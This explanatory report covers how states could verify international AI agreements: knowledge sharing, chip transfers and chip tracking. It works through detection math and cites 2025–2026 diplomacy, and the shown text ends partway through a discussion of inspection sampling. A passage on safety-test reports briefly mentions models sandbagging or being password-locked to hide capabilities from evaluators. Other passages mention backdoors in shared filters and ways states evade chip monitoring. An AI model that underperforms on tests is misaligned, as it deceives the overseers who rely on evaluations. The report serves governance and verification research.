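# Verifying International AI Agreements: Knowledge Sharing, Chip Transfers and Emergency Preparedness

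## Which AI agreements can be verified today?

Some states are considering international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Under these, one state might tell another about dangers it has found in AI systems or supply hardware for building them, or the two might prepare together for an accident. Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement assesses whether another is complying, such as satellite photography of a building, an inspector's visit or a cryptographic check on a computer file. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, describes verification as especially valuable where trust is still developing. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated a range of possible AI agreements by how far states could verify them, and judged that some could go ahead with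 the verification methods available at the time.

The AI systems covered here are mostly large models. Developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of text, images or other data. Anyone with the trained weights and enough hardware can then run the model, a process called inference. Large-scale training and inference both use AI chips, which are processors specialized for these calculations. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings that supply the necessary power and cooling. "Compute" means this hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. Chips are easier to verify than weights, data and program code because inspectors can count them, whereas the others are files, which a state can hardly prove it has not copied.

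The state that tries to show its compliance is the prover, and the state that checks is the verifier. In many agreements each state is both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows both terms from computer security. In its account, states first declare what they have or do, the verifier checks the declarations, and enforcement may follow if the declarations are false. Nuclear nonproliferation also separates verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

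Unilateral verification uses satellites and intelligence services and needs no help from the other side. At times it has been enough. Harack and colleagues recount that the naval powers of the early twentieth century left inspections out of their treaties because they thought nobody could hide a naval buildup. States also verified nuclear arms agreements from a distance until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which introduced inspectors. Inspections are a form of cooperative verification, in which the party being checked, called the prover, admits inspectors or hands over data.

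Earlier work on AI had already borrowed from this tradition. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, grouped ten methods by the cooperation that each one requires:

- National technical means, which need nothing from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Access-dependent methods, which need its permission: inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers.
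- Hardware-dependent methods, which need agreed rules on chip design: automatic tracking of a chip's location, and automatic reports of unauthorized use.

They also described how a state could evade these methods. It could put a data center underground and release the heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant to mask its power consumption, buy through shell companies, or use older chips. Since no single method is foolproof, they proposed combining several so that one could catch what another misses. But they aimed only to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers, and finding a hidden data center does little to show whether a state has shared all it knows about a risk. Harack and colleagues instead started from the agreements and asked what a verifier would have to find out for each.

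Cooperating with verification involves a transparency-security tradeoff, because the information that proves compliance may also expose secrets or weaken the state that provides it. Inspectors who visit a military base to look at nuclear weapons may also learn about the host's capabilities and weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. For AI, the sensitive information is often the location of chips. A list of every chip's location would greatly help a verifier, but if an army depends on those chips, the list would also help an enemy choose targets. The tradeoff is less severe when a check reveals only the fact in dispute, or when foreign intelligence services already know the rest.

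A state also has a harder time proving that it lacks an AI capability than proving that it has one, since the first requires showing that no hidden team or facility exists. Verifiers therefore begin with declared sites while also searching for signs of undeclared ones.

### Why states want to be able to check

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates how detection affects an agreement. In one version, two rival states promise each other restraint. If both comply, each gains 3 points a year, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each state gains one more point by cheating, whatever the other does, so in a single encounter both cheat and get 1 point each instead of 3.

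Repeating the deal can make it hold if each state can find out what the other did. Suppose that after every year there is a 90 percent chance the relationship lasts another year, so its expected length is ten years. Two states that always comply then expect 30 points each. A state that cheats throughout without being detected expects 40, so it does better than by complying. If the other side discovers the cheating in the first year and never complies again, the cheating state expects 4 points for that year and 9 for the rest, and this total of 13 is less than it would get by complying.

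The cases in between follow from a little algebra. Write δ for the chance that the relationship continues and p for the yearly chance of discovery, and assume that a deceived state notices nothing until its checks turn something up. The value V of cheating then satisfies

V = 4 + δ[p/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)V],

while compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ). Compliance pays when p is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). With δ at 0.9 the verifier needs only one chance in eighteen each year of catching the cheat. With δ at 0.5 it needs one in two.

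Real states may ask for much better odds. In the game, a victim can make up its losses by punishing later, but an adversary that gained a lasting military advantage from one year of cheating would have little to fear from later punishment. Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand significant certainty about AI because of its potential strategic value. Wasil and colleagues want reliable warnings that arrive before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Enforcement matters too, because detection does little to deter a state that expects no punishment.

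States spent decades solving the problem of verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Governments do therefore sign agreements they cannot verify when they believe they could tolerate a violation. Whether they would do so for AI depends on how much power they think a hidden AI program could bring.

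Being able to verify an agreement does not guarantee that states will sign it. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, sees structural barriers to AI cooperation that no inspection scheme would remove. It argues that the United States, which hosts many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. A lasting system of governance may emerge only in a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination.

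### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues sorted agreements into five families by what a verifier would need to check. They left out agreements that are self-verifying, such as a payment into an account, and those that no observation could verify, such as declarations of intent.

States can transfer knowledge, such as research findings, information about AI risks, practical know-how or safety techniques. They can also transfer resources, including chips, remote access to chips, finished models and a share of the money that AI earns. States that pool resources put them into a joint project under a common institution, much as Western European countries did with coal and steel after the Second World War. Preparing for emergencies means building systems that detect dangerous AI activity on computers, alert other states, and stop or contain the activity. Regulation, the broadest category,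 requires the development and use of AI to follow shared rules.

One or two example agreements from each family were rated twice, once as if states implemented them immediately and once assuming five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits* | Yes, with political limits* |
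| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits* | Yes, with political limits* |
| Pool resources | Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Computational emergency detection and response | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Regulate data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

*The sending state must find the risk of misuse tolerable.

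The ratings in the table are as of July 2025. The agreements rated favorably have precedents. States have long shared sensitive knowledge and equipment, for instance in civilian nuclear energy, and Harack and colleagues consider the AI versions roughly as verifiable as those earlier arrangements. Pooling scores best because joint institutions are usually designed to let members see how their contributions are used.

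Emergency preparedness and data center rules score "no" because both depend on claims about what computers are calculating, which are hard to check credibly from outside. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in a plain-language summary of the work that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Weapons agreements remain difficult to verify after five years of effort also because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary devise a countermeasure, so few armies will let a foreign verifier look.

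Both ratings of "yes, with political limits" depend on the footnote. In a chip shipment, the sender can count what it sends and the receiver can count what arrives, though the receiver may also want proof that nobody has tampered with the chips. The sender mostly worries that the receiver might later resell the chips or hand them to its army. Moving a transferred chip, model or piece of knowledge to a forbidden user or use is called diversion. Harack and colleagues concede that without general political alignment, a receiving state will find it very difficult to show that its controls on people and equipment are sufficient.

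Even with a "yes" in the table, the receiver could therefore divert chips without the sender noticing. The sender checks what it can and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it expects to gain 10 from the deal and to lose 100 if the receiver diverts the chips, it should sign only if it puts the chance of diversion below 10 percent. It might accept a deal with a close ally with hardly any inspections, but refuse one with a rival even under strict inspections. Better tools would lower the estimated chance of diversion somewhat, but Harack and colleagues expect only marginal gains from them over the next few years, with later misuse still the crucial limit, so the rating is the same in both columns.

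The footnote to the "yes" for chip transfers lets states accept whatever the checks cannot show, so that rating arguably depends partly on how much the two states trust each other. The "no" for emergencies has no such allowance. If it did, some friendly governments might find a modest emergency agreement good enough already. Chip transfers are still easier to verify, because a sender can at least count chips, but the difference is probably smaller than "yes" and "no" suggest.

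### What the ratings rest on

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions, so that a scheme which works on paper would have a chance of working under bad conditions:

1. Developers can train a large model across many scattered data centers with minimal loss of efficiency. A verifier then has to watch small sites as well as large ones.
2. Algorithms may improve rapidly, so that the same quantity of compute yields much greater capabilities.
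3. Militaries, intelligence agencies and other security-sensitive institutions will use AI for secret purposes.
4. Future treaties may have to subject even those secret uses to detailed rules, so that verification must be compatible with secrecy.

Google had already trained one of its Gemini models across several data centers when the paper was written, which supports the assumption about scattered training. The assumptions about secrecy make verification hardest, because under them the tradeoff between transparency and security applies in full.

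An agreement rated "yes" under all four pessimistic assumptions should also be verifiable in easier circumstances, but a "no" may be too severe for an agreement that covers only commercial AI. Harack and colleagues say near-term mechanisms might be workable for less sensitive civilian systems, though they would serve militaries poorly. The researchers made no comparable allowance for reluctant governments. The improvement in the five-year column depends on serious effort, and they expect AI computations to stay largely unverifiable without the political will to build verification into key infrastructure.

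The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements. The paper's 27 authors based them on a literature review and informal conversations across fields such as cryptography, machine learning and international relations. They describe the ratings as approximate and note that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. The table gives no detection rate or margin of error, so readers can't tell whether a "yes" would satisfy a state that needs a one-in-eighteen chance of catching a cheat or one that needs nine in ten. The entry on emergencies calls for particular caution, because the authors say discussions of the subject are "in their infancy" and ask readers not to treat their claims about it as definitive.

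Harack and colleagues do not appear to have revised the table, as its publication page is still dated 3 July 2025 and shows no later edition. Harack returned to the subject in *AI Verification* (April 2026) but gave no new ratings. He argues that existing technology is probably enough to start verifying AI of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, while a more complete system would need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. He does not assume that current technology could protect state secrets against a determined great power.

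Engineering proposals have continued to appear. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, posted on the Oxford initiative's site, specifies a device for monitoring the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. Developing a demonstration version is estimated to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research nonprofit, proposes a larger system that would use taps on network cables to record which workloads ran on the prover's hardware. Both are still plans, and neither gives a reason to change the 2025 "no" for data center rules until someone has shown such equipment working between states that distrust each other.

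## Can a state verify shared AI knowledge?

When one state shares knowledge about AI with another, the receiver wants to know whether the information is true and complete, and the sender wants to know whether the receiver will guard it and use it only as permitted. The sender is therefore the prover while the two states discuss the content, and the receiver becomes the prover once it has the information.

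### What states might share

Harack and colleagues limit the problem to knowledge that is not public and that takes some effort to verify. They describe four kinds:

- Research. States might agree to exchange all their findings of a certain type, for example between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.
- Knowledge of risks and opportunities. States might report newly discovered hazards, or send industry data to an international body that summarizes them.
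- Development know-how. This includes the practical skill of building and running AI systems, which a state could pass on through confidential technical reports, infrastructure designs and site visits.
- Safety technology. States might give each other tools that make AI systems safer, whoever owns the systems.

A state could also hand over a finished model, or let foreigners use one over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which carries a user's request to the owner's computers and returns the answer. Harack and colleagues count both as transfers of resources. But a finished model's weights are a file, which raises most of the same difficulties as a document.

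Some kinds of shared knowledge are easier for the receiver to check than others. A research result often comes with enough detail for someone else to repeat it. But if a state promises to train foreign engineers, Harack and colleagues expect that confirming what the trainees have learned may be somewhat harder than confirming that a dataset is authentic and complete.

### Is the information true?

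Harack and colleagues define information as authentic if it is true as far as the sender knows and the sender produced it by the agreed process. A state therefore keeps its promise to share authentic information if it passes on a preliminary finding that later turns out to be wrong, but not if it invents an experiment whose result happens to be right.

The most robust check is to repeat the work. A receiver that can rerun an experiment or follow a proof line by line hardly needs to trust the sender. This works only for some knowledge, because nobody can rerun an accident at a company and some results cost too much to repeat. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even a moderately significant AI system cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so confirming a finding about how such a system behaves during training would be expensive.

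A receiver that cannot repeat the work can interview the people who did it. The International Atomic Energy Agency can already interview nuclear staff whom a state has declared. Harack and colleagues consider interviews workable when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, the sender can keep anyone who witnessed a violation away from interviewers, or employ only people whose loyalty it trusts. The same problem limits efforts to give staff a safe way to report violations.

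The receiver may also come to trust the process that produced the information if the sender opens part of its digital infrastructure, such as the system where its researchers record their tests. A cryptographic commitment can make these records much harder to tamper with. The sender runs each file through a public algorithm that turns it into a short string, and gives the receiver only the string, which does not reveal the file. If the sender later shows the file, the receiver can recompute the string and check that it matches the original, since any change to the file would produce a different string.

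Commitments also let the receiver check a large set of files by examining a random sample. Suppose a state has committed to 1,000 test records, 20 of which are false. The receiver picks 100 at random, asks to see them and repeats the tests. The chance that the sample includes at least one false record is about 88 percent, or about 99 percent if the receiver picks 200. But if only one record is false, a sample of 100 has a 10 percent chance of including it. Sampling is therefore likely to expose repeated falsification but could easily miss a single false record, even an important one.

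Finally, the receiver can compare what it has been told with what its own intelligence services or trusted allies know. This may be the only check available for a secret program. But Harack and colleagues note that, with intelligence in general, a state that knows of a violation may keep quiet because an accusation could reveal how it found out. The receiver may therefore know that a report is false but be unable to say so publicly.

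### Is anything missing?

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration of its nuclear activities is correct and complete. Harack and colleagues cite these two criteria as a precedent for verifying shared AI knowledge. They keep "complete", meaning that the sender has withheld nothing relevant in violation of the agreement, but replace "correct" with "authentic", because states may want to share AI findings that nobody yet knows to be correct.

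A declaration can be accurate but incomplete. For example, a state could describe ten nuclear sites correctly and omit an eleventh. Visiting the ten declared sites, however many times, cannot prove that the list is complete, because that requires showing that no other sites exist. A claim to lack an AI capability also requires proof of a negative.

Hidden AI knowledge is harder to detect than hidden nuclear material, because a secret finding may exist only on one computer and in the heads of a few people. Harack and colleagues say that the recipient of shared research can check it fairly easily, but that it might be impossible to know whether other, undeclared research took place.

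They see two general ways to gather evidence of completeness. One is to cover every source. If all research of a certain kind takes place in a few known facilities, done by a limited number of people, then a system that transmits everything from those facilities transmits all of that research. The receiver still has to believe that no other facility does this work, but it now has to rule out a smaller number of possible undeclared laboratories instead of thousands of possible missing documents.

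The other way is to compare parallel evidence. The sender might provide its research archive, its budgets and access to its staff, and it would have to falsify all of these consistently to hide a project. This assumes that a state can easily manipulate one stream of information but will struggle to manipulate many. The comparison is only as reliable as the streams are independent, so three reports that one ministry compiled from the same database count as a single piece of evidence.

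Verifiers of other AI agreements can also use the fact that chips are finite. If a state accounts for how it used 95 percent of its chips, any hidden activity must fit on the remaining 5 percent or on undeclared chips. This probably does little to help verify shared knowledge, because testing a finished model takes far less computation than training it, and the most sensitive product of a research program may be a two-page memo.

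### An example: a warning about biology

Suppose state A warns state B that A's institute has tested a particular model and found that it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The test had 200 questions about steps at which untrained people usually fail. Experts judged 140 of the model's answers good enough to be useful, compared with 60 from volunteers who had only a search engine.

B can confirm much of this if it has the questions, the marking scheme, the exact settings and the same model. If the weights are public, B runs the test on its own computers. Otherwise, A can arrange access and provide a fingerprint, a cryptographic commitment to the weights, so that B can later confirm that it tested the right model. B's own experts mark the answers. If they accept 134, random variation in the model's answers and small differences in marking could easily explain the gap of six, so B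 can treat the result as confirmed. If they accept only 70, B would have reason to ask whether A sent a different model, used different settings or made the number up.

Other parts of the warning are harder to verify. B would have to recruit its own volunteers to confirm the figure for the volunteers. It would also need a long and costly trial, with people doing harmless versions of the work, to confirm that the answers would help somebody in a laboratory and not just impress experts on paper. B might reasonably skip the trial and accept that part of the claim on trust, particularly if acting on the warning takes little money or effort.

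B cannot learn from any of this whether A ran other tests. A may also have tested a model that its own army uses, or found a simple way to remove the safeguards from a popular commercial model, and mentioned neither. A would send the same true report about the 200 questions whether or not it was hiding other tests, since a false report would risk exposure for no benefit. B's successful rerun is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change how strongly B suspects A of hiding tests.

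To lower the suspicion, B has to look where the hidden tests would be. Write π for B's initial estimate of the chance that A is hiding something and d for the chance that one search would find it if it exists. Assume that searches raise no false alarms and are independent of each other. After n searches that find nothing, the chance that A is hiding something is

π(1 − d)ⁿ / [π(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − π].

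If B's initial estimate is 30 percent and each search has a 40 percent chance of success, the estimate falls to about 20 percent after one empty search, 13 percent after two, and between 8 and 9 percent after three. Rerunning the reported test leaves the estimate at 30 percent because that search has no chance of finding anything (d = 0).

The three searches might be interviews at A's institute, a review of its spending on expert graders, and an investigation by B's intelligence services. A might also require every declared laboratory to register each test, with a commitment, before running it. B would then notice if a laboratory withheld an embarrassing result, because the registered test would have no report, but registration would not reveal tests at undeclared laboratories.

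State A may have legitimate reasons not to report, which makes the absence of a report even harder to interpret. The questions and answers in a biological test can be dangerous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive national security information, which could leak to the other side. The Biological Weapons Convention faced a similar problem. Harack and colleagues recount that offensive and defensive work in biology are so similar that effective verification would have required collecting information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets. Confidential computing, which lets two parties run a test without showing each other their data, might ease the problem for tests that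 A admits to having.

B can see dangerous help for itself, but if A had instead reported that a model gives none, even establishing the report's authenticity would mean proving a negative. B could rerun the 200 questions and get no dangerous help, but a 201st might elicit it. The model may also be sandbagging, or performing below its real ability during a test. Harack and colleagues mention password-locked models, which show a capability only to someone who knows the password, as an unsolved problem for testing. An agreement to exchange warnings should therefore be much easier to verify than one to exchange safety certificates.

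### What the receiver does with it

After sharing the knowledge, the sender has to worry about theft and about diversion, through either onward transfer or forbidden use. Harack and colleagues expect the receiver to address these risks with controls on its personnel, digital infrastructure and AI hardware, all of which it would have to open to verification.

Unlike diversion, theft is usually something both sides want to prevent, although the receiver may spend too little on security if most of the damage would fall on the sender. But to prove that its security is good, the receiver has to show how it protects its files, which could help the sender break in. Bucknall and colleagues suggest international standards for protecting model weights, including methods for a third party to verify the security measures without access to the weights. They add that states should share only the general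 standards and keep their own implementations secret.

In November 2026, the United States and nine partner countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security (VOA, 2026). Its definition of sensitive technology covers knowledge as well as goods and software.

Diversion is harder to rule out, because inspectors can't count knowledge the way they count chips. An inspector who finds the file the sender provided still doesn't know how many copies exist. Asking for the file back doesn't rule out diversion either, since the receiver can keep a copy and the people who have read it will remember its contents.

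How much the sender can still check depends on the form in which it shares its knowledge.

| What A provides | What B can check on arrival | What A can check afterwards | Can A withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written report | Any results that B can repeat | Very little, unless a leaked copy turns up | No |
| Safety tool | How it behaves, and its code if A supplies the code | Whether B uses it in places that inspectors may visit | No, unless A has built in a hidden switch |
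| Model weights | How the model behaves, and whether the file matches A's fingerprint | B's declared staff and data centers, but not hidden copies | No |
| Internet access | The answers, and the model behind them if A's hardware supplies evidence | Which accounts use it and how much, and for what if the agreement lets A look | Yes, by closing the accounts |

A written report is the hardest kind of shared knowledge for the sender to monitor, since the receiver can use it without special equipment. Model weights are slightly easier to monitor because the receiver needs AI chips to run a large model, and the sender can ask to see the data centers where those chips are kept. A fingerprint computed from the weights would help the sender recognize an exact copy of the model elsewhere, but changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. Harack and colleagues note that the sender may also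 owe the receiver verifiable information about how it trained the model.

If the recipient uses the model over the internet, the weights stay on the sender's computers, so the sender can stop the service when it discovers misuse. Suppose misuse does the sender 10 points of harm a month, and the sender has a one-in-four chance each month of discovering it. Misuse over the internet then lasts four months on average and does 40 points of harm. If the sender has handed over the weights, misuse continues after discovery until the model is obsolete. If that takes three years, the harm is 360 points. If the sender stands to gain 20 points from the arrangement, it could accept internet access as long as it put the chance of misuse below 50 percent, but should hand over the weights only if it put that chance below about 6 percent.

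Internet access also leaves some gaps in what A can verify. B could resell its access or give the answers to someone the agreement excludes, and A would see only an ordinary account making ordinary requests. Harack and colleagues therefore expect B to provide credible information on how it prevents resale and misuse.

The sender's control also creates risks for the receiver. A could cut off the service in a political dispute, and Harack and colleagues warn that a state may find it dangerous to build important infrastructure on access that another state has not seriously committed to maintaining. B must also consider whether A is running a weaker model than promised or copying B's data. Several independent streams of evidence from A's hardware could settle these technical questions, but they can't show whether A will continue the service next year, because that depends on A's political commitment.

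An agreement could ease senders' worries by covering only general methods and leaving out proprietary techniques, as Harack and colleagues suggest doing to protect intellectual property. But a sender could then withhold an awkward finding by calling it proprietary, and the receiver would have to see the finding to dispute that.

### Two attempts to share nuclear locks

States have faced both sides of this problem before with permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Harack and colleagues draw two cases involving such controls from Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of how states transfer nuclear safety technology to each other.

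The United States shared the technology with its main enemy, the Soviet Union, to help the Soviets centralize control over their nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the Americans shared basic designs in the early 1960s. They say this was possible because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

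The case needed little verification. The American government wanted the Soviet Union to have better locks, and it had little reason to fear diversion, since a third country that obtained the design would have learned how to lock its own weapons. A receiver that gets a simple design can study it and build the device itself, so it doesn't have to trust a foreign component.

By contrast, when the United States considered sharing sensitive nuclear control technology to help secure Pakistan's arsenal, the Pakistani government feared that the technology might let the Americans stop it from using its own weapons. Harack and colleagues report that no approach available at the time could resolve this uncertainty.

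Pakistan worried about authenticity, which none of the four checks addresses well. A lock can pass every test and still contain a second way in that only its maker knows about. Questioning American engineers would not have helped, because those who knew of a hidden control would have been the least likely to mention it. Pakistan needed proof that the device did nothing else, which again meant proving a negative.

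Safety tools for AI could easily end up in the same position. Suppose A offers B a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and B's government would have to run all its AI traffic through it. B will ask whether the filter also sends copies of that traffic to A, or whether a certain phrase makes it block everything. A could reduce this fear by giving B the method and letting B write its own software, much as the Soviet Union received designs. But A will be less willing to do this if the method reveals how A's own filter works and where it fails. The early locks avoided this problem because explaining them revealed so little, and it is far from clear how many AI safety tools are like that.

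### What rivals could safely exchange

Bucknall and colleagues have examined which areas of technical AI safety suit cooperation between rivals. They consider four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, also make models more useful. It might help the rival more than oneself. It might expose other sensitive information, for instance about the power grid or the networks that a safety study examines. And it might give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as inserting a backdoor into shared software.

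They apply these to four areas, and judge that rivals would find it easier to research verification methods and write common protocols than to share infrastructure and evaluate models jointly. They do not tell states to avoid the harder two.

Verification research scores well because it mostly confirms existing claims. A method that shows how much computation a training run used, for example, does not improve the next model. The main danger is that one side plants a weakness in a jointly developed method and later uses it to feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such methods in the open and rewarding people who find flaws.

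Common protocols are written rules, such as a definition of an AI incident or a procedure for assessing risks. They score well because they record what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal a secret. They also avoid most of the verification problem, because they contain no private knowledge that either side could withhold. But a state learns less from such an agreement than from a rival's unpublished findings. Bucknall and colleagues also acknowledge that states and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

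American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-authors. Cooperation between the two governments was much more limited when Bucknall and colleagues wrote. It included a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

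Friendly governments have gone further and tested models together. The American and British AI safety institutes have done so, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot testing exercise with software from two of its members: Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues think such general testing software probably exposes no sensitive national infrastructure.

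A joint test provides replication without the delay, because both institutes see the same model give the same answers. If they use the same software, they can more easily trace a disagreement to the model or the marking. Neither has to trust the other's report of that test. However, a joint test can't show that the institutes have shared everything they know, since each may still run further tests at home and keep the results to itself. Allies can accept this limitation. Rivals face a further problem, because a test question about a weapon may reveal what the state that wrote it knows about the weapon.

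The United States and China nevertheless announced in 2026 that they would discuss testing. In September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent told CNBC he wanted protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents and hostile non-state groups. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

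Bessent was more specific in a speech on November 10. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange was to take place at a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week.

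The first accounts of that meeting gave few details. According to the Chinese summary, reported in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would look like or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent mentioned an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange testing methods, but no public account showed that either had handed anything over.

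If the exchange takes place, its verifiability will depend on what the two sides mean by best practices. Guidance on designing and marking tests would resemble the common protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for rivals. The actual questions would fall under evaluations, which they consider harder. Each government could fairly easily check whether the method it received is useful by trying it on its own models and seeing whether it finds problems that existing tests miss. But this would not show whether the other side uses the method at home or has kept back a better one.

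Without a written text, it is also unclear what each side would have to share, so a verifier cannot tell whether anything has been left out. Both governments have good reason to keep their test questions secret, since a developer who knows them can train a model to pass. Harack and colleagues recommend running secret test content on transparent infrastructure as good practice for verification. A Chinese official could then inspect the software that runs an American test, and an American official could inspect the software that runs a Chinese one, without either seeing the other side's questions.

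## Can a state verify where transferred chips are?

A state can track AI chips much more easily than it can track shared knowledge, because making another chip takes a factory that very few companies can run. The sender can count the chips it ships, give each one a unique identifier and look for the same chips years later. A chip that turns up in a forbidden country is clear evidence of diversion, although a chip's location doesn't reveal what it computes.

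### From the factory to the data center

Suppose state A agrees to supply state B with 100,000 AI chips, on condition that they stay in B's declared data centers. The first check takes place at the factory. Inspectors could monitor production because few companies and plants are involved, according to the notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, and probably only two or three plants run the process used to make most of these processors. Two or three companies also dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The notes suggest monitoring memory production and processor fabrication first, then packaging, testing and server assembly.

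Records from these points should agree. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory and the packaging plant used 808,000 stacks, enough for 101,000 chips. If the plant reports 100,000 finished chips, it must account for the other 1,000, for instance by showing the rejected units. To hide some of its output, a manufacturer would have to falsify its suppliers' records as well as its own.

The manufacturer enters each finished chip in a registry under its serial number. Newer chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, and the registry can store the matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signature. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed a rule that would create much of the same record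 by requiring companies to notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

Resale makes a registry hard to keep up to date. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip's usual route to its user may include a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be the US export-control agency, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

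During shipping, A and B depend mostly on seals and counting. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a crate, though it can't prevent it. On arrival, officials from both states can check the seals, read the serial numbers and sign the same list. A sender can also hide a tracker in the shipment. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly done this with shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. But the tracker only shows where the crate is, so it is of little use once somebody unpacks the chips.

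Inspectors at the data center have to check each chip's identity as well as count the chips. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how a smuggler can show auditors non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Inspectors can expose such replicas by connecting their own equipment to a chip and having it sign a random number. A replica without the real chip's secret key can't produce the right signature, even if its sticker shows the right serial number.

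Between visits, seals on the server cabinets and cameras at the exits can show whether anyone has removed equipment. Nuclear inspectors use both for the same purpose. A video tour, in which the inspector directs someone carrying a camera through the building, is a cheaper substitute for some visits. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the host can stage or manipulate such a tour more easily than a physical visit, for instance with AI-generated video.

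The registry also needs a rule for broken chips, because otherwise B could report a diverted chip as scrap. If 3 percent of the 100,000 chips fail each year, B could claim that 3,000 missing chips had failed. Requiring B to hand over or publicly destroy each failed chip would prevent this, though it would add some shipping and paperwork.

### How many chips should inspectors check?

Inspectors can rarely check every chip, so they choose some at random. If a share f of the chips is missing and the inspectors check n of them, the chance that they find at least one missing is about

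1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 percent are missing, that chance falls to about 26 percent, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to raise it to 95 percent.

The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share of the fleet that is missing and hardly at all on the fleet's size. But if an army diverts 1,000 chips to a secret project, those chips are a smaller share of a larger fleet. In a fleet of 10,000 chips they make up 10 percent, and about 30 checks give a 95 percent chance of noticing the diversion. The same chance takes about 300 checks in a fleet of 100,000 and about 3,000 in a fleet of a million. A sender that worries about a fixed number of diverted chips must therefore increase its inspections in proportion to its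 sales.

Three assumptions behind the formula can easily fail in practice. The first is that inspectors always notice when a chip they choose to check is missing. If good replicas fool them half the time and 1 percent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of discovering a missing chip, instead of 95 percent.

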